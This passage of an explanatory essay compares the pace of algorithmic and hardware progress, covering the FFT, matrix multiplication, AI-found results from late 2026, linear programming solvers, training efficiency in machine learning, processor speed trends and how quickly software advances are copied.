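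The FFT faced none of the usual obstacles. It becomes faster than the direct method once there are a few dozen samples, or even fewer, and its rounding errors are smaller. The existing alternative was slow, and engineers already had computers and signals to analyse. Carl Friedrich Gauss had described essentially the same method around 1805, when nobody had enough data to need it. The FFT caught on about two years after Cooley and Tukey published it, which was 160 years after Gauss.

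The FFT soon led to a faster way to multiply large integers, which Strassen and Arnold Schönhage published in 1971. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) calls their method "far from being galactic", meaning that it is useful in practice, since a widely used arithmetic library relies on it. According to Communications of the ACM, that library uses other methods for numbers below a few hundred thousand digits.

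| Result | Year | Wide use | Practical gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomory's cuts | 1958 | about 1998 | solver 2.5 times faster |
| Fast Fourier transform | 1965 | about 1967 | 100-fold at 1,024 samples |
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 1969 | about 1990, for some large matrices | up to 12.5% per level |
| Ellipsoid method | 1979 | never as an LP solver | none |
| Karmarkar's method | 1984 | early 1990s, as barrier methods | 20-fold over the original simplex on one problem |
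| AKS primality test | 2002 | never | none |

### The AI results of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singled out new ways to compute Fourier transforms and multiply integers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The Fourier method takes about n (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10⁻¹³. For a signal with 10⁸⁰ samples, about the number of atoms in the universe, that would save roughly one step in two trillion, if each step took as long as a step of the n log n method. The applied mathematician John Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now".

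For multiplication, ε was even smaller, at 2⁻¹⁸². The algorithm would save nothing on any number that people will ever multiply, but David Harvey, who found the n log n method with Joris van der Hoeven in 2019, considered the improvement enormous because of its growth rate. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) points out that every earlier improvement since 1971 had saved less than a factor of log log n, which any fixed positive power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows. He found the result plausible after questioning an AI model about the proof for two weeks.

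Other people quickly improved the exponents. The website Big O Speedrun lists a multiplication bound with ε of about 0.0015, which a person checked on 11 October. This ε is 10⁵² times the original, but it would save only about half a percent on a number with three million digits, before counting any extra work per step.

On 24 November OpenAI published the full answer for the Fourier transform. It takes about N times the square root of log N steps, and a machine-checked proof confirms that no method can do better. This is a much larger reduction, but Maier (2026) calculates in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that for a million samples it is at most a factor of four or five. If each step of the new method takes C times as long as an FFT step, the methods break even when √(log₂ N) = C, or N = 2^(C²). With C = 5, that is 34 million samples. With C = 10, it is about 10³⁰, far more data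 than anyone could store.

The constant C is unknown because the paper gives neither explicit constants nor an implementation. The paper counts only the steps that combine two numbers and leaves out the time spent fetching data from memory, which is most of the running time in real FFT programs. The method may also multiply by numbers so large or so sensitive to rounding that ordinary computer arithmetic would make the answer useless. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

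Matrix multiplication followed the same course. In October OpenAI lowered the exponent from 2.3712 to 2.25, and in November it proved that 2.25 is the lowest possible. By AI Impacts' formula, the October result is a discontinuity of roughly a thousand years of progress at the average pace since 1990, or about 16 years at the average pace since 1969. Running times in practice did not change. Even if the constants were equal, the new method would be only about three times faster than the previous record-holder on matrices with 10,000 rows, and that record-holder is itself galactic, meaning that it is faster than simpler methods only on matrices too large to occur in practice. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, also sees no change for practical computing. Rafael Pass has since given a constructive proof, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition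 of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives an explicit algorithm, though an explicit algorithm can still be galactic.

This makes the exponent a poor stand-in for software progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) groups it with Stockfish ratings, Gurobi's speed and four other series, and finds no clear acceleration in any of them. Repeating the analysis after October would show a huge acceleration in one series, the exponent, which does not measure how fast programs run.

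A further result concerns SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an AI-found algorithm that solves formulas with n variables and clauses of any fixed length in a number of steps around:

2^( C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n) )

This disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to n. But if C is 1, the exponent for a million variables is 0.97n, barely below the n required to try every assignment. Recht, who relied on ChatGPT to read the paper, reports that the algorithm tries every assignment unless there are more than 10^(10²⁵) variables. Solvers based on clause learning have no such guarantee, but they routinely handle industrial formulas with a million variables.

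### The linear programming results

OpenAI's November release also settled what Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* calls the two big open problems in optimization. One was whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. For the ellipsoid method and Karmarkar's method, the limit on the number of operations also rises with the number of digits in the problem's data. If the workshop's desks earned $400.37 instead of $400, the limit would go up, even though the number of variables and constraints would stay the same. The limit for OpenAI's algorithm does not depend on the number of digits.

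The practical benefit of a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming is likely to be small. Commercial solvers store every number with about 16 digits regardless of the problem, so very long numbers never slowed them down. A new method would have to beat simplex, barrier methods and PDHG on ordinary problems, and a strongly polynomial bound is no evidence that it would.

The other problem concerns the simplex method's route. In the workshop example, getting from no furniture to the best plan takes two moves along the edges of the feasible area. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that the number of moves needed between any two corners is never more than the number of constraints minus the number of variables, which is also two in this example. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allowed any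 polynomial number of moves, remained open until OpenAI's model disproved it with a machine-checked proof. Kalai, who had organised an online collaboration on the question in 2010, wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that he was especially happy about what the result reveals about the geometry.

The disproof means that a simplex method that only moves from corner to corner can't always finish in polynomial time, however cleverly it chooses its moves. Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest counterexample in the paper has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an AI system she asked. More importantly, real simplex programs slightly alter the constraints as they run, and she and her colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such alterations runs in polynomial time. The disproof therefore explains why these alterations, which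 programmers were already using, are valuable.

### Does fame predict a slow payoff?

Sherry and Thompson found that better algorithms in their textbook sample do not usually come with much larger constants. Textbook authors favour algorithms that are worth teaching, so the sample is biased towards practical ones. The list of famous breakthroughs is biased towards impractical ones, because theorists celebrate a result for answering an old question, whether or not the algorithm is fast.

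The travelling salesman problem provides an extreme example. A 1976 algorithm guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and for decades nobody knew whether a better guarantee was possible. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the factor of 1.5 by 10⁻³⁶. If the shortest route were as long as the observable universe is wide, this would reduce the guaranteed maximum length by less than a nanometre. Their paper was famous because it showed that 1.5 was not the limit.

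Many of the largest practical gains came without a famous theorem. In *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, Hoefler (2026) multiplies high-precision matrices on graphics processors by splitting the work into many low-precision multiplications. On one NVIDIA chip, this is up to 83 times faster than using the chip's own high-precision circuits, partly because the chip has few of them. Users still get the speed-up immediately. The mathematics, which reconstructs a large number from its remainders, is many centuries old.

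Selection explains why so many famous results are never used in practice, but not why there are delays among those that are. Clause learning was held back for five years until Chaff made its steps fast, and the dual simplex method for over three decades until it had a good rule for choosing moves. PDHG took about a decade to be used on large linear programs. Like Gomory's cuts, all three were useful ideas that lacked a supporting technique. A delay of years or decades seems common for ideas that depend on other advances, but an idea with a low crossover and no strong competitor can spread almost immediately, as the FFT did.

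The 2026 results are most likely to matter soon in codebreaking. A faster attack on a scheme in use only has to work at one key size, and an attacker may be willing to spend a lot of money on a single run. In *What AI math is like*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) judges most but not all of the new algorithms to be galactic (faster only on inputs too large to arise in practice), and names a rumoured attack on elliptic curves as a possible exception. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects that some of the algorithms still to come will break encryption that people use today.

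## Algorithmic progress in machine learning

During training, a machine learning program learns from examples by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by counting the arithmetic operations needed to train a program to a fixed score. If the best method needs half as many operations as the best method of a year earlier, the halving time is one year. The count doesn't depend on processor speed, so researchers don't have to rerun old programs on old machines.

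### Separating the method from the larger run

A new system usually combines a new method with a larger training run, and its score reflects both. Suppose two methods score as follows on a test.

| Training computation (units) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 43 |
| 10 | 50 | 56.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 83.5 |

Suppose the record on a benchmark is 50, set with an old method and 10 units of computation. Two years later, a laboratory scores 70 with a new method and 100 units. The old method would have scored 60 with 100 units, so the larger run explains ten of the twenty extra points. The old method would need 1,000 units to reach 70, so the new method needs a tenth as much computation for the same score. That is 3.3 halvings in 24 months, or a halving time of about seven months.

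The new method saves much less computation on a small run. It scores 43 with 1 unit of computation, and the old method needs 2 to reach the same score, so the halving time at that scale is two years. Most early studies assumed that a method saves the same fraction of computation at every scale.

### Early estimates

The diminishing accuracy gains that Grace reported in 2013 come partly from measuring them in percentage points. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and so does raising it from 95% to 97.5%, but the second gain is half as many points.

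The field's best-known jump came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with 15.3%, while the next-best team had 26.2%. Their program, AlexNet, was a neural network trained on two graphics processors. If errors had kept falling by the same percentage each year, this gain would have taken almost six years instead of one, so the discontinuity was about five years. Two earlier results are weak evidence of a trend, but AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years. AlexNet's jump was therefore probably smaller than AlphaGo's. It also depended on faster hardware and on a much larger collection of labelled photographs than earlier researchers had.

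Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which means the amount needed halved about every 16 months. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would have become 11 times faster in the same seven years.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a statistical model to many ImageNet results instead of following one score. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, and finds that better algorithms contributed about as much to progress as larger training runs.

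Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for language in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They scored models on how well they predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. A later version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Larger training runs contributed even more to the improvement in scores than better algorithms did. In a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the researchers warn that they did not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

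Their model also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with better methods may also train larger models, in which case the model cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of larger size. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, Ho concedes that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate and calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

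### Two changes that matter more at scale

Ho's estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran ablations to find the sources of this gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a modern program and measure how much more computation it then needs to reach the same score.

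Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. The product of the individual gains implies that the modern program should be 21.7 times as efficient as a typical design from before 2017, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured. The researchers also included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better training text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The total was still only about 76-fold.

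These experiments were small, so Gundlach and colleagues next checked whether any of the gains grew with scale. They compared the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, with an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a poor score, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

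The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a new rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra computation into a larger network. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that the network and the text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results on small runs, but by 2023 the newer one reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, assuming that developers had followed the older one. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88% of a total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This total differs from Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

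The factor of 352 is the least certain part. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM results had to be extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope of a curve produces a large error in the result. An earlier draft put the total at 6,930-fold, twice the revised figure. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap between them.

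If the result is roughly right, laboratories with small budgets have gained far less from algorithms. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold in a decade, while hardware that doubles in speed every two years improves 32-fold.

The measured rate also depends on the program used for comparison. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last, would gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM but keep a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A high rate measured against an old method is therefore no evidence that researchers are still finding improvements. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such changes as weak evidence against projecting past rates forward.

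### Better data

Studies of this kind usually attribute to algorithms any progress that larger training runs do not explain, including progress from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that data accounts for a large part of the progress attributed to algorithms. The ablations could not settle this because they scored models on predicting text, and scores on different collections of text cannot be compared.

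Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea with an experiment much like the time-leap test for SAT solvers. They took one published training method and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest had the same effect as using 12 times as much computation, and switching from the oldest method to the newest had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

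Multiplying those two factors gives 44, but moving from the 2019 method and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency only about 15-fold in six years, or 57% a year, so the gains overlap. The halving time is about 18 months, more than twice Ho's. Scale may explain part of the difference. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large models have room for mediocre text as well. They also think better methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models cannot show.

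### What counts as an efficiency gain

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, lists three estimates for language models with halving times of six to eight months. The estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One is Ho's figure for predicting text, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the price of using finished models.

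Much recent progress has come after the main training run, when developers train a model further to follow instructions or to reason at length. A reply to an earlier version of the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that this also counts as an efficiency gain, since a small model with the extra training can match a larger one without it. This comparison only works if the larger model can reach the same score. For advanced mathematics, perhaps no feasible amount of the older training would have been enough. The gain would then have no definite size, just as the speed-up has no definite size on a problem that an old solver never finished.

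Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, also makes efficiency gains hard to measure. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Counting only DistilBERT's training gives a gain of over thirtyfold, but that training required the larger model.

Estimates that include more of these gains are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the computation needed to match an existing ability falls. Its overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho's best guess for all training has risen to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

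### The falling price of a given score

Prices are easier to observe than training runs, which companies now mostly keep secret. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a score has just been reached for the first time, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

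These are prices for running a finished model, so they reflect efficiency in use rather than in training. They also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 improved by about 49% a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) limited the effect of margins by looking at models that anyone can download and run, which sellers can hardly mark up. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they attributed about a threefold improvement a year to algorithms.

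A 13-fold fall in a year is 3.7 halvings. Algorithms would account for 1.6 of these, or perhaps two fifths of the fall, and hardware for 0.6. The other 1.5 would come from competition, subsidies and differences between the studies. The algorithmic share is rough because *The Price of Progress* covers an earlier and shorter period and found a total fall of only 5- to 10-fold a year.

One of Roodman and Bye's examples shows that prices can fall by more than efficiency improves. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. That period ends around 30 July 2026, when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The company cited 20% lower serving costs and over 15% better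 efficiency in generating text, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*. Together, those gains would justify a cut of about 30%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that at its old price Luna would have lost to a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart.

### Why the record looks smooth

The ablations give little support for the steady stream of small improvements that a halving time suggests. Improvements that save the same fraction at every scale account for only 12% of the reconstructed gain. Most of the rest came from two changes whose value grew as developers used about four times as much computation each year. The number field sieve improved the factoring record in the same way. Better data may have brought many small gains, though progress there was also uneven. In Patel and Han's experiment,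 a large collection of text called the Pile did much worse than the one before it.

The data are also too sparse to show any jumps in progress. The statistical models assume a constant rate, so they produce a smooth curve even if progress was uneven. Direct comparisons of individual AI models give wildly varying results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate held for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which rates models on a common measure of ability, had too few suitable models to test whether gains depend on scale.

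The transformer may have been a fairly large jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was worth a factor of 77 at the scale of 2017, which is about four years of progress at Ho's halving time and eight at Hernandez and Brown's. Both figures are below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Reasoning models instead changed the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best score on its index of AI ability has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

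The table compares halving times for machine learning with those for solvers and chess. The solver figures are for running time and the machine learning figures are for training, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Software | Time to halve the computation needed |
|---|---|
| LP solvers, 2001–2020 | 6 years |
| MIP solvers, 2001–2020 | 3.5 years |
| SAT solvers, 2007–2011 | 3.3 years |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 19 months |
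| Small language models, 2019–2025 | 18 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Language models of all sizes, 2012–2023 | 8 months |

Machine learning has improved faster than the solvers did over these periods, although MIP solvers came close to the 16-month pace between 1997 and 2002. Small language models have improved at about the same pace as Stockfish. Only the eight-month figure is much shorter than Stockfish's 19 months, but its range of 2 to 22 months includes 19, and it counts gains that appear only in large training runs.

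## Whether software progress was smoother than hardware progress

The cases so far use different measures, such as Elo points and decimal digits. To make them comparable, the table gives each field's largest advance in years of progress at that field's usual rate. Cells are blank where the data do not allow a figure.

| Domain | Measure | Usual yearly gain | Largest single advance (years) | Quality of the data |
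|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | problems solved, out of 400 | 4.7 problems | 6 | good, reruns on one machine |
| LP solvers | speed | 12% | under 5 | good since 2001 |
| MIP solvers | speed | 22–68% | 3–8 | good, but timeouts blur the rate |
| Chess | Elo rating | 54 points | 4 | long series, changing hardware |
| Go | amateur rank | 1 rank | 6–13 | fair, few games at the top |
| Factoring | digits in the record | 5.5, later 1.7 | 6 | exact results, uncontrolled effort |
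| Codebreaking | operations needed | | about 170, at the hardware rate | approximate, mostly famous failures |
| Fusion simulation | effective speed | close to hardware's | | weak, from a funding request |
| Textbook algorithms | steps for a million items | 15% (median) | | broad, but theoretical |
| Image recognition | error rate | 9% fewer errors | 5 | weak, two earlier results |
| Image recognition | training computation | 68% | about 1 | few data points |
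| Language models | training computation | 2.8-fold | 4–8 | very wide error range |
| Processors | benchmark speed | 52%, falling to 4% | | good |

Only codebreaking and Go pass AI Impacts' threshold of a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and AlphaGo passes it only when compared with the slow trend of the few years before it. The table omits two larger jumps. Chaff's jump on one collection of SAT problems equals 69 years of earlier progress because the earlier rate was close to zero. The fall in the exponent of matrix multiplication equals a thousand years of earlier progress, but it made no program faster.

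The MIP range comes from a chart by Robert Bixby. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), a survey of Lovász's work, reproduces the chart and gives a total software speed-up of 3.5-million-fold from 1990 to 2019, or 68% a year. The release that introduced modern cutting planes was almost ten times as fast as the one before. At 68% a year, a tenfold gain takes a little over four years. If the two versions came out a year apart, the newer one was therefore about three years ahead of trend, or about eight years ahead at the 30% a year that Andrea Lodi's comparison implies.

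MIP solvers became ten times faster in one release, while the average desktop computer took about ten years to do so after 1992. Measured by the size of the steps, software progress was clearly less smooth than hardware progress. Converting each jump into years of progress at a field's usual rate makes fast-moving fields look smoother, because the same jump equals fewer years. At the LP solvers' rate of 12% a year, a tenfold gain would equal 20 years of progress.

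### The hardware record

The usual measure of processor speed is SPECint, a set of ordinary programs that testers time on each new computer. Thompson (2020), Sherry's co-author, gives these growth rates in a set of conference slides:

| Period | Growth in processor performance per year |
|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | 12% |
| 2015–2018 | 4% |

*Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) finds a milder slowdown, with annual growth falling from 26% in the 1990s to 10.5% on the 2017 version of the benchmark. It covers the average desktop computer, while the higher rates apparently describe the fastest processors. It dates the break to around 2007, although the growth it measures had already fallen to 14% on the 2000 version.

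Clock speeds stopped rising quickly because of heat. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that faster clocks then needed more power than was economical. Clock speeds had risen from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. Thompson calculates that at that pace they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but a typical chip that year had six cores running at 4 gigahertz.

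More cores help with many tasks at once but not with one task that a program must do in order. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured both kinds of performance per dollar, along with the arithmetic speed of GPUs. Their estimates, converted from logarithms to ordinary yearly percentages, are:

| Period | Processor, one task | Processor, many tasks | GPU |
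|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 29% | 80% | |
| 2005–2015 | 15% | 29% | 39% |
| 2015–2022 | 6% | 12% | 21% |

The GPU series starts in 2006, and the 6% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. How much overall progress in computing slowed after 2015 depends on how much computing moved to GPUs. Assuming GPUs made up 1% of computing in 2006, performance per dollar across both kinds of chip improved by about 4% a year from 2015 to 2022 if the GPU share grew by 10% a year, and by 21% a year if it grew by 30%.

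The slowdown encouraged the move to specialised chips. When ordinary processors improve quickly, they soon catch up with a specialised chip, and its designers have little time to recover their costs. Thompson estimates that a chip 100 times faster than an ordinary processor needed a market of about 83,000 units when ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, but only 15,000 when they improved by 8%.

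These records contain no hardware jump equal to ten years of progress, which at 52% a year would have required a processor 66 times faster than its predecessor. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because processor speed was not among the 38 trends that AI Impacts checked for jumps. The closest area it checked was telecommunications, where it found no jump of more than ten years. The published curves are also smooth partly because SPECint averages many programs, and because both *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* and Coyle and Hampton fit straight lines to scattered results on a logarithmic scale.

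A user can still get a sudden improvement by moving a program to a different kind of chip. Eric Lu estimated a tenfold saving from using GPUs to factor RSA-260. Ordinary processors were improving by 12% a year on many tasks, and at that rate the same gain would have taken 20 years.

Hardware progress was smooth from year to year, but its growth rate was not stable. A forecaster who extended the 52% annual growth trend from 2003 to 2018 would have expected processors to become about 530 times faster. By Thompson's rates, they became about nine times faster, so the forecast would have been nearly 60 times too high. AI Impacts' formula would not capture this slowdown, because it measures only progress that comes ahead of the trend.

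### Why averages hide jumps

Suppose a benchmark has a hundred problems, each of which takes 1,000 seconds to solve until someone finds a trick that cuts the time to one second. These discoveries come at separate times, five a year for twenty years. Progress on each problem therefore consists of a single thousandfold speedup.

Speed-ups are usually averaged with the geometric mean, which multiplies the hundred speed-ups together and takes the hundredth root. One thousandfold discovery on a single problem raises this mean by about 7% (1,000^(1/100) ≈ 1.07), so five discoveries a year improve the benchmark by 41% annually. At that rate, a thousandfold gain equals 20 years of progress on the problem it affects, but it moves the average forward by only about ten weeks.

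If the discoveries came at random instead of exactly five a year, most years would have between three and seven, giving yearly gains of 23% to 62%. A year without any would be very rare. Grace found a similar pattern in real software.

Adding up the running times instead gives a completely different curve from the same discoveries.

| Year | Problems made easy | Speed-up, geometric mean | Speed-up, total time |
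|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 32 | 2 |
| 15 | 75 | 178 | 4 |
| 19 | 95 | 708 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Measured by total time, progress is slow for 19 years and then speeds up sharply, because the few remaining hard problems take up nearly all the time. Grace avoided this measure in her SAT analysis because the slowest problems would have determined the result.

Averaging also fails to smooth progress when one idea helps many problems at once. In the example, 33 problems would have to become easy at the same time to raise the geometric mean tenfold. Cutting planes had an effect of that size on MIP solvers in 1998, so the jump is visible even in an average over a large collection. A jump in a broad average is therefore a sign of a method that helps with many problems.

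Small improvements also make progress look smoother, even on a single problem. A hundred changes that each make a program 3% faster make it 19 times faster in total, but no single change would be noticeable on a chart. Stockfish's developers work in much this way. On one chess rating list that Grace examined, covering 2006 to 2013, two new versions of Rybka produced obvious jumps, while twelve other changes at the top of the list are hard to see.

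Finally, people replace benchmarks when they become too easy. A record that moves to a harder test each time the old one levels off will look steadier than the record on any single test. Once a program scores close to 100%, a test can't measure any more progress, and something similar happened to SAT solvers on the 2004 competition problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that programs took 15 years to match people on a standard test of reading handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on a language test called GLUE.

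### Hanson's puzzle

In 2013 Robin Hanson noted that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate to computing hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, a gain hardly any other useful product had matched. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, he wrote that the similarity "cries out for explanation". Huge companies develop hardware through tightly coordinated internal research, while algorithms come from what Hanson called "many small artisans", who copy each other and work on their own special problems.

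Hanson considered four explanations. Digital technologies might improve faster than others, but he noted that many do not. Better programming tools might help both fields, though experts in neither gave them much credit. Better algorithms might drive hardware progress, but that was not the account he had heard. He preferred the fourth explanation, that better hardware drives algorithmic progress, either by letting researchers try more ideas or by making methods with high fixed overhead worth using. If so, he argued, self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains without better hardware.

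Hanson counted hardware and software growth rates as similar if they were within a factor of two of each other, which is a loose standard for exponential growth. If hardware improves by a factor of 10⁷ in thirty years, any software gain between about 3,000-fold and 10¹⁴-fold would count as similar. In one of his examples, the simulation of many bodies attracting each other, the gains were 10⁷ from hardware and 10¹⁰ from software.

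The match between software and hardware speed-ups also depends on the choice of hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a 780,000-fold software speed-up for MIP from 1991 to 2015 and a hardware speed-up of about 570,000-fold from 1993 to 2015. The average desktop computer became only a little over 100 times faster between 1992 and 2025, so the hardware figure must also reflect much larger machines. The MIP software speed-up was thousands of times larger than the desktop speed-up.

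Rates of improvement differ enormously across software in general, as Sherry and Thompson's survey showed. Commenters on Grace's report gave examples from outside her six domains. On one benchmark, a 2012 web browser ran JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, 134 times as fast as a 2002 browser on the same machine, a gain of about 65% a year. Another commenter cited a talk describing a 20-order-of-magnitude improvement over three years in methods for checking that a computer did a calculation correctly. Data compression, by contrast, has a mathematical limit that rules out such gains.

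Rates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that some fields were bound to improve about as fast as hardware, and people comparing algorithms with hardware have reason to pick fields where both contributed. Selection probably explains most of the coincidence, but there is also good evidence of a real link between algorithmic and hardware progress.

Larger machines make some methods worthwhile. The number field sieve overtook the quadratic sieve only when people could factor numbers of more than about 120 digits, and the transformer's advantage seems to grow with the size of the training run. In the time-leap test for SAT, a third of the total gain appeared only when new programs ran on the new machine. For the same reason, the textbook algorithms' gains are larger on bigger problems. Larger machines cannot explain all software progress, because new SAT solvers also beat old ones on a computer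 from 1999.

Hanson's other proposed mechanism was that researchers need computing power to find better methods. He therefore predicted that serial algorithms would improve more slowly, because single processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate, while parallel algorithms would keep improving at the same pace.

The evidence is mixed. The LP plateau that Bixby described began just after gains in single-processor speed slowed, and the simplex method is a typical sequential algorithm. The best recent LP gains on very large problems came from a method suited to GPUs. But Gurobi's dual simplex method was improving again by 2026, long after the slowdown. Among SAT solvers that run on one core, the 2021 winner solved 47 more of the 2022 competition problems than the 2018 winner, which matches the gain over the ten years before 2018. *Algorithmic progress in language models* remarks that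 optimization algorithms continued to advance rapidly while hardware gains stalled, which is fair for MIP but not for LP.

One-core programs may have been the wrong place for Hanson to test the idea that experiments limit research. A researcher can try out a one-core program on a thousand problems by using a thousand cores, so the speed of experiments depends on how many tasks a given budget can run at once. Performance per dollar for many tasks run at once still grew by 29% a year from 2005 to 2015, about twice as fast as for single tasks. Progress in one-core programs after 2004 is therefore compatible with the idea.

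AlexNet is the clearest example of hardware helping researchers find improvements. In an email that Grace reprints, the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that AlexNet's team had used a well-established kind of network. He credited their success to a "ridiculously efficient" GPU program, which trained the network in about a week on one machine, so they had time to try various tricks over eight months.

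## How fast software advances are copied

AlexNet's lead lasted about a year. Its creators released their GPU program, and most teams in the 2013 ImageNet competition entered networks of the same kind. A different group won with an error rate below 12%, compared with AlexNet's 15.3%. Without copying AlexNet, a rival improving at the earlier rate would have needed about five years to match it.

A jump gives one group a lasting advantage only if others cannot soon match it. AlphaGo's jump equaled six to thirteen years of progress, but DeepMind published the method in January 2016. Within about a year, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, was beating top professionals online.

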